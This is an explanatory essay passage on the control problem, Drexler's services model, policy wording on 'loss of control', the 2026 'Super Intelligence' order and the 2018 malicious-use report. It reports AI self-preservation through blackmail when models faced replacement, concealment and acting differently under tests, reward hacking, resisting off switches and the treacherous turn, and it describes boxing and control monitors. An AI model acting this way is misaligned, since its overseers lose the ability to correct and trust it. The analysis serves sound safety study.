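| Family | Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Isolate the system and restrict its communication | It may persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out |
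| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation pay, through rewards or the presence of rivals | It may become able to seize the rewards or defeat the rivals |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit its hardware or information | A system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Test for signs of danger and shut the system down if they appear | It may avoid the tests, or its developers may simply restart it |
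| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down the rules or goals it should follow | Nobody can state human values precisely enough |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest goals with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is itself hard to define |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what it should value | A mistake in the procedure affects everything that follows |
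| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with a mind that has decent values and enhance it | The values may change along the way |

Boxing shows the difficulty with capability control in general. A system that communicates with nobody is safe, but its owners get no benefit from it unless they let some answers out, and each answer might be an attempt to influence them. Bostrom thought capability control could help during development but was at best temporary, because people who build a superintelligence will eventually want to use it.

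Direct specification fails through what Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is what they wrote, so it has no reason to act on what they meant.

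Bostrom gives the most attention to indirect normativity, which is meant to avoid this. Yudkowsky's version, the best known, would have the machine do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This leaves the hard moral questions to a better thinker, but somebody still has to decide whose wishes count and what to do if people would disagree even then, and to write the procedure in code.

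*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, describes a more modest way to make a machine accept correction. The machine's goal is to serve its user, but it is uncertain what the user wants. If an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10, the expected value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine first lets the user switch it off, and the user knows which case is true, only the good action goes ahead and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

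So a machine can have a reason to leave its off switch alone, and self-preservation is less inevitable than a quick reading of Bostrom suggests. But that reason disappears if the machine is certain about what the user wants, because it then gains nothing by waiting for the user's decision. If the user is unreliable, the machine may do better by ignoring the switch, and with these numbers it does better once the user makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time.

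### Drexler's alternative

The most thorough challenge to this picture came from inside FHI. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined the institute and wrote a long technical report there, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people had imagined advanced AI as a single mind with a will because they were used to thinking about human beings. He expected something more like an economy, which he called "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each provide a service, including the development of new services.

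His favourite example is translation. An excellent translator needs to know about history, chemistry, sport and human motives, so a superhuman translation system might have very broad knowledge of the world, but it would still only turn one text into another. Taking over a power station would not improve its translations, and developers who train for speed and low cost would remove any tendency to waste effort on such plans.

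Drexler then uses orthogonality to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve a goal that ends in five minutes. Self-preservation and unlimited resources are useful mainly for goals with indefinite scope and duration, and he thinks people can divide almost all practical work into tasks with limits. He grants that narrow goals are not automatically safe. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once pointed out to him that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess might try to turn everything available into chess-playing hardware.

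On this account, an intelligence explosion could come from automated research, with AI improving very quickly across many tools and laboratories. No single system would need to rewrite itself, and people could inspect the parts and test each product before using it.

He gives a similar answer to the treacherous turn. If one superintelligent adviser may be lying, its users can ask several with different training, information and roles, and reward some of them for finding mistakes in the others' answers. A conspiracy would need nearly all of them to take part without seeing what the others were doing, so adding more untrusted systems can make the arrangement safer.

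This works only if the systems differ. Systems trained on the same data by the same method may share the same faults, just as ten laboratories that rely on one risk assessment can all make the same mistake.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. Its most serious doubt is whether people would give AI systems only limited tasks. A company that wants a project run for a year does not want to write ten thousand small assignments, and would pay well for an agent that could work without them. Drexler thought such agents would be available as products, but argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without them.

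Events have partly supported each side. Developers do sell AI as a service, and they build and test it much as Drexler described. They also compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which brings back goals that extend over time. Drexler had acknowledged a version of this danger. In his example, a system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price. His report is more useful as a plan for avoiding the control problem than as a forecast that the problem will not arise.

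### What laboratories have seen so far

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* before large language models existed, and one of his guesses now looks wrong. In 2012 he thought a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The leading systems instead start by learning to predict human writing. They have a good grasp of what people usually mean and can discuss ethics at length, which makes the book's perverse instantiations less likely in the form he gave them. But under the orthogonality thesis, a system can know what people want without wanting it, so these abilities do not show that the systems have the aims they describe.

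AI laboratories have seen several of the other behaviours he predicted in their own tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies and either told them that they were about to be replaced or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from all the developers sometimes took harmful steps, including blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left few harmless alternatives, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

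OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that models sometimes concealed what they were doing. Training greatly reduced this concealment but did not end it. The models also recognised some of the tests, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. This is a small-scale version of the problem with evidence that Bostrom described. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming exercises went on to misbehave in other ways, so a badly specified objective can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task in question.

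These findings support the claims that systems can resist replacement, exploit badly written objectives and behave differently when they detect a test. They also support the objection that clumsy deception comes before skilful deception, since the researchers caught the deception in these cases. Bostrom's argument usually assumes that a system has one stable final goal and plans everything around it, which the findings don't show. A model may protect itself in one scenario because the text resembles a story in which a machine protects itself.

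Nobody has tested the last step of the argument, in which a system hides its aims throughout development and then overpowers its makers, and nobody could test it safely. A perfect treacherous turn would show no earlier sign in a system's behaviour, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Researchers would also need to learn something about the system's goals from its internal workings.

### From "control problem" to "loss of control"

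By the late 2010s, researchers had largely replaced the term "control problem" with "alignment", meaning the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell began writing about "value alignment" in 2014. "Control" suggests a struggle with a machine that has different goals, whereas "alignment" covers ordinary failures in present systems and gives engineers a problem they can work on. In Bostrom's terms, the field turned its attention to motivation selection.

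In 2023 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, revived the term "control" with a narrower meaning. It used "AI control" for safety measures that should work even if a model is trying to get around them, such as having a weaker but trusted model check its work. This is close to Bostrom's capability control, though Redwood designed it for systems that are not yet superintelligent.

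Governments chose yet another phrase. The official texts address overlapping problems, but their wording varies despite the common label "loss of control".

| Text | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" | Something a model might make possible |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | A source of risk |
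| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | A risk that developers must assess |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | A possible future outcome |

At the first AI Safety Summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, named after the place where Good and Turing had worked. Its phrase, "issues of control", is the vaguest of the four. It could refer to a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a machine that takes over the world, and governments as different as those of the United States and China could accept it. The EU's AI Act later listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks it says international approaches have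 identified. The wording is so unusual that the Act's drafters very probably took it from the Declaration. But "alignment with human intent" is a term used by alignment researchers in general, so it isn't evidence of FHI's influence in particular.

The American order was more specific. It helped define a "dual-use foundation model" by three risks: evasion of human control, weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks. The order has since been revoked, but California's SB 53 includes nearly the same three items in its definition of catastrophic risk.

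The EU code comes closest to Bostrom's argument. It lists things that might cause people to lose control of a model, including self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Three of these correspond to goals in his 2012 paper, and deception makes the treacherous turn possible. However, the list doesn't use his wording, and by 2025 any AI safety researcher could have written it. FHI plausibly influenced the code, though probably indirectly.

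The International AI Safety Report, which scientists led by Yoshua Bengio write for governments, is the only one of the four to define loss of control as hard to reverse, a feature it shares with existential risk. The code of practice has a lower threshold, since a developer's inability to shut down a model can count even if it lasts only an afternoon. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control that was hard to reverse, but that they were improving in relevant ways and had become more likely to tell a test from real use.

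The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from a 2025 meeting of researchers, uses "control" in yet another sense. It divides AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control, which means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. This sense also applies to ordinary machines such as lifts, and does not assume superintelligence or a conflict between the machine and its makers.

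Members of the US Congress were slower to take up the subject. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman had meant the remark literally, and the exchange shows how unfamiliar the idea still was even to senators interested in AI.

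By September 2025 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "artificial superintelligence" and a "loss-of-control scenario" and would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for such dangers. A little over two years earlier, Blumenthal had read the idea of superintelligence as a point about employment.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

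In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI should have a new name, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the president's new name for AI was already a term of art.

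Trump signed the order on 29 September, and the White House published it online as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

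Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the change is only in vocabulary for now. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a separate legal definition for Congress to consider.

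Bostrom's definition requires a system to outperform people in virtually every field, but the statutory definition sets no standard of ability. A filter that predicts which emails are spam and a program that recommends films both count as Super Intelligence under the order, even though neither can do anything outside its one task.

The two definitions also treat goals differently. In the statute, people set the objectives and the system works towards them. Bostrom's control problem begins with the possibility that a machine's real objectives differ from the ones its makers intended. Congress wrote the statute to organise research funding and coordination, not to address that possibility. But officials who use it to define "Super Intelligence" have applied Bostrom's term to a description that omits his problem.

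Bostrom used "superintelligence" to name a danger as much as an opportunity, but the order's drafters chose the word as praise. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes their view that it better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". Trump came closer to Bostrom's meaning in conversation in early December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

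Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that describes a project as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The double meaning of "superintelligence" could cause trouble in legislation. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, the ban would apply to systems far beyond human ability, but under the executive branch's, it would also cover spam filters. That same week, Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, only for frontier language models that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it.

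## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

The control problem is about machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But a machine that does what its user wants can also be dangerous, because the user may be a criminal or a dictator. Sandberg writes that FHI's AI governance work dealt mainly with risks that involve no human malice, and he names the 2018 report as a work that went beyond them.

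### A workshop on "bad actors"

The workshop that led to the report, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", was held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Sandberg credits FHI with organising it, but FHI shared the work with two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER co-chaired it. Eight of the 36 listed participants were affiliated with FHI. The list includes people from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, as well as specialists in drones, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

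On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which defences seemed most useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants and to further experts. The finished report came out a year later. Cussins (2018) noted in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that the report's authors came from 14 institutions. These included FHI, CSER, OpenAI, EFF and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors acknowledge that they still disagreed about many things.

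### Six properties and three changes

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as anything people do that is intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They consider only technology that already existed in 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Their argument starts from six properties of AI.

| Property | Why it matters for security |
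|---|---|
| Dual use | Researchers cannot easily avoid producing work that could also do harm |
| Efficiency and scale | One attacker can do the work of many |
| Ability to exceed human performance | Some attacks become possible that no person could carry out |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | People may be more willing to attack victims they never see |
| Rapid diffusion | Others can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks |
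| Unsolved weaknesses | Attackers can exploit flaws in the AI systems that other people rely on |

From these properties they derive three changes. AI expands existing threats, introduces new ones and alters the typical character of attacks.

Existing threats expand mostly because attacks get cheaper. Fraudsters have long had to choose between sending the same crude message to millions of people and carefully researching a few wealthy victims. Suppose the careful approach costs $100 of skilled labour per target and works one time in 50. It is profitable only if each success brings in more than $5,000 on average. If software cuts the cost to $1 and works just as often, that threshold falls to $50, so almost anyone becomes worth targeting. People who lack research skills or don't speak the victim's language can also take part.

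New threats have two sources. AI can do some things that hardly anyone can, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not, which attackers can exploit when people rely on those systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that attacks will become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more often aimed at the weaknesses of AI systems.

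The report applies this scheme to three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, and physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure, especially with drones and other robots. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception that damage a society's ability to debate truthfully and govern itself. An attack can belong to more than one domain, such as when hackers steal a candidate's emails before an election.

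The political domain includes governments as possible attackers. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, police arrest a man who has complained online about corruption and bought supplies for a protest, because a predictive system has flagged him. "You can't argue with 99.9% accuracy," an officer tells him. But that accuracy doesn't show that he is likely to be dangerous. If ten people in a city of a million are dangerous, and the system is wrong about 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 1,000 innocent people along with the ten, so about 99% of the people it flags are innocent.

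### Four recommendations and the charge of secrecy

The report's four main recommendations are modest. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. More people should be brought into the discussion, including civil society, businesses and the general public.

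The report's clearest example of a practice worth borrowing is red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's systems, within agreed limits, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The report calls for AI developers to use red teaming extensively.

*Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of research on AI in hacking, says that the report names no specific methods for forecasting, preventing or mitigating malicious use. This is a little harsh, since the report suggests measures such as red teaming, payments for people who report flaws, and security features in AI chips, though it presents most of them as questions for further research. The report says that it aims to draw attention to possible measures, and that highly specific proposals might turn out not to be viable.

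A more serious worry is that the report favours secrecy over open research. It discusses whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings, and suggests three ways to limit access. Researchers could assess the risks before they publish, let customers use a system through a central service without seeing how it works, or share some results only with trusted organisations. AI companies have since done all three. OpenAI weighed the risks of GPT-2 before its staged release, many leading models are available only as a service, and Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The report is most likely to have influenced the GPT-2 release, because Brundage worked on both.

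The report anticipates the objection by stressing the benefits of openness, warning that a company might cite misuse when its real motive is commercial, and asking anyone who withholds research to explain why in public. Organisations that agreed withholding was worth considering still disagreed about when to do it. EFF's Peter Eckersley was the report's fifth author, and a year later EFF criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2.

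Brundage and colleagues also doubted that restricting access to code could stop well-resourced attackers, who can steal it. They expected restrictions to work better against less capable attackers. This still seems right, but even those attackers are harder to restrict once a model's weights are published. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can run a capable open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

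The report is more vulnerable to criticism over the concentration of power. It expects large technology companies to become "technological safe havens of the masses", because they have the data and reach to protect their customers, and it concedes that this would concentrate data and power further. Someone who fears powerful companies may find that more troubling than delays in publishing some research.

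### Scoring the forecasts

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, identified no publicly documented attack that used AI. Its examples came from demonstrations by security researchers and from invented scenarios, so it was fair to call it speculative. But it also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

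The report's accuracy is difficult to judge strictly because its scenarios were not meant as definitive forecasts and were limited to technology that seemed plausible by early 2023. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can therefore show whether the report identified the right dangers, but not whether it got the timing right.

| Expectation in 2018 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of the labour in hacking | AI did 80–90% of the work in one reported intrusion | Correct |
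| AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws | The number of recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026 | Correct |
| AI makes new kinds of cyberattack possible | AI has mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale | Mostly not yet |
| Attacks become harder to trace | AI companies can detect some misuse of their own services, but not of models that attackers run themselves | Mixed |
| Fake video becomes hard to recognise | Most people in one study missed fake videos even with a warning label | Correct |
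| AI makes propaganda more persuasive | Large effects in open conversations, very small ones in a covert campaign | Partly correct |
| Messages tailored to each person work better | Some studies find a small benefit and others find almost none | Doubtful |
| Terrorists and criminals use robots that steer themselves | Few public cases | Mostly not yet |

### Intrusions and software flaws

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. The attackers allegedly belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, but their evidence stops in December 2025. In November 2026, Schneier (2026)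 wrote in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* that AI systems find and exploit flaws in code largely autonomously.

Bengio and colleagues think that AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that it has played a limited part in the theft of data and passwords. This fits the argument about costs, because a convincing personal message used to take a lot of skilled labour.

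The discovery of software flaws shows the change most clearly. The 2018 report describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The winning program later did badly against human experts. In a more recent DARPA contest, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software.

By mid-November 2026, the year's total of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, the technology site Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too, from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later. Still, somebody can fix a flaw once it is recorded,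 so the total is a better measure of discovery than of harm.

Attacks have become easier to trace in one respect. People who use a company's AI service leave a record there, and the company can close their accounts and publish what they did. The report didn't allow for this when it predicted that AI would make attacks harder to trace, although it follows from the report's own suggestion of central access. Attackers who run their own models leave no such record.

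### One point in eight weeks, 21 in one conversation

Brundage and colleagues thought protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. Two experiments in 2026 suggest that this depends on how the manipulation reaches people.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially good evidence because people can report a new opinion without acting on it. Most earlier studies had only asked people whether they agreed with a statement before and after reading or talking to an AI.

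Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the hidden influence that the 2018 report warned about. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points. One possible reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy.

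AI can therefore be very persuasive once someone is willing to argue with it, but a propagandist still has to get people to talk to it. Bengio and colleagues note that it often costs more to put content in front of people than to produce it. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their services found little evidence that people had shared the campaigns' content widely. Only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated.

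The 2018 report also warned of propaganda tailored to each reader. Some studies find that personal tailoring adds about three percentage points to an AI's effect on opinion, while others find little or no benefit. The computing power used to train a model may matter more in the long run. In a study of 17 models, each tenfold increase added about 1.8 points to the effect.

The report's forecast about fake video has proved the most accurate. It judged that methods for recording and authenticating video were still ahead of forgery in 2018, but expected forgery to catch up. In one later study, people recognised AI-generated videos only 10.7% of the time, and a warning label raised this to 21.6%. The report warned especially about invented footage of politicians, but much of the documented harm is more private and includes fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. An early sign of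 this came in late 2017, while the report was being written, when face-swapped pornography began to spread online.

### Robots and physical attacks

The evidence is most limited on physical security. The report predicted a growing gap between attackers, who could buy cheap drones and download free software, and defenders, who would need expensive equipment. The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Both armies use cheap drones in enormous numbers, and some can follow a target without a pilot. But the report warned especially about small groups and individuals, and few publicly known cases involve terrorists or criminals using autonomous robots.

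Incident databases do not settle the question. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses records that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected up to the end of August 2026. The main kinds of harm in those records include harm to physical safety, rights and economic assets, but these categories do not show whether anyone intended the harm.

The 2018 report's chapter on physical security is about drones, cars and other machines. The report gives little attention to help with biological and chemical weapons, which governments now consider one of the gravest forms of misuse, and it mentions biology mainly as a field with useful experience of dual-use research. In one well-known criminal case, AI provided information rather than controlling a machine. A man blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, injuring seven people, and the city's police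 said he had used ChatGPT in his planning.

### An official category of risk

In 2018, work on the social effects of AI paid more attention to unintended harm, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate attacks. Deliberate harm has since become a standard category. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists "malicious use risks" first among the risks. Malicious use is also listed first in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, and in the 2026 edition, where the other two categories are malfunctions and systemic risks.

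The 2026 edition divides malicious use into crime and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It has no separate section on drones or on state surveillance, which comes first in the 2018 report's list of political threats. The writers had full control over the content and limited this edition to risks from the most advanced AI, which may explain the omissions. But governments also commissioned the report, and most governments would rather read about criminals and foreign hackers than about their own misuse of AI. Bengio told Transformer that politicians' possible use of AI to strengthen their hold on power gets too little attention.

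Five of the 2018 authors, including Brundage and FHI's Allan Dafoe, were informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, a direct link between the two reports. Both use the phrase "malicious use", but it is too common to show that one borrowed from the other. Citations are firmer evidence of influence on researchers. For example, *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a classification of real cases, cites the 2018 report.

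In November 2020 the EU police agency Europol, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. Like the 2018 report, it covered AI both as a tool for attackers and as a target. The similar title suggests some influence, but Europol and Trend Micro already had cybercrime specialists who could have made the same distinction independently.

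Among AI companies, OpenAI uses wording closest to the report's. It published "Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors" in February 2024 and two further reports on "malicious uses of AI" in February and June 2025. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites all three. Google preferred "adversarial misuse", and Anthropic called its publication a threat intelligence report. Three of the 2018 authors worked at OpenAI when their report came out, so they may have brought the phrase to the company. The practice of publishing such reports came from cybersecurity firms, which had reported on hacking groups for years. In that sense, the AI companies followed the 2018 report's third recommendation, to borrow from computer security, whether or not they had it in mind.

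### Misuse, accident and structure

Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, published *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* with Remco Zwetsloot a year later, in February 2019. They argued that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents look mainly at the last step before the harm, where they find either a person with bad intentions or a system that failed. This leaves out how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

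One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons feels fairly safe as long as some of them would survive a surprise attack. If AI makes hidden submarines and missile launchers easier to find, the country has more reason to fire first in a crisis. AI would then make war more likely even though nobody misused it and every system worked as intended.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" deliberately excludes such "system-level threats", including a race in which developers neglect safety to stay ahead of one another, though it calls these threats real, important and urgent. This was a reasonable way to limit a long report, but it becomes a problem if a government adopts the report's categories and forgets what they exclude.

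Schneier gives an example of how easily the same harm can arise with or without intent. In 2015 regulators caught Volkswagen selling cars with software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it. Engineers had deliberately written the software to cheat. Schneier then imagines engineers who ask an AI for software that gives the best performance and still passes the test. The AI might find the same trick without anyone meaning to deceive the regulators. He considers this kind of hack worse than a deliberate one, because people might never find out.

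The pollution would be the same in both cases. A structural explanation would begin with a test that software could recognise and a market that rewarded companies for passing it cheaply. Testing cars on ordinary roads would make the trick much harder, whether a person or an AI thought of it. Punishing dishonest engineers would help only if the trick was deliberate.

The 2018 report also sometimes gives structural explanations, although its stated scope is malicious use. It observes that people whose personal data leaks from a badly protected company usually cannot improve that company's security, and suggests that regulation may have to change the company's incentives. The thief acts maliciously, but the data is easy to steal because most of the harm falls on people other than the company.

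Later policy documents reflect this criticism only in part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers from May 2026, describes AI risks as systemic because they come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. But when it suggests asking people which kind of risk worries them most, its examples are accidents, adversarial misuse and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category for systemic risks, which it divides into effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Its summary treats the pressure on developers to put speed before safety as an obstacle to managing other risks rather than as a systemic risk.

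## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The 2018 report covered no more than the next five years. A year later, in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considered everything people might ever invent.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

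Bostrom's main example changes one fact about nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

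In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard could ask other physicists not to publish, but he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. The US government could close physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. In the optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, societies would break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb.

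### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. Global governance is also limited, so countries have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

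Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is 1.2 billion of eight billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. By comparison with the GDP threshold, the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

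This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from many such disasters. Bostrom set it there because he wanted to know when people who dislike surveillance or world government would have good reason to accept them, and he thought the prospect of losing whole regions would be enough.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation can still avoid devastation by changing one of the conditions.

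### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to emissions |
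| 0 | People accept a technology as worth the risk and turn out to be wrong | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet |

A Type-1 technology can be very easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

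In the Type-2 cases, people with ordinary motives cause the damage. Cold War nuclear deterrence would have been much weaker if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, and fear alone might have led one side to attack. Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence could likewise push the leading developer to launch an unsafe system. In the "worse global warming" scenario, where temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C, no single driver or factory owner does much harm, but nearly all have a reason to continue.

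Type 0 covers accidents. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about six megatons, and at most eight. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

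Atmospheric ignition isn't a clear example of Type 0, however. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1% risk, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, which would make it a Type 2a case. Bostrom therefore prefers the example of a particle accelerator that turns the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but their analysis could also contain a hidden error.

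### Stopping invention or changing people

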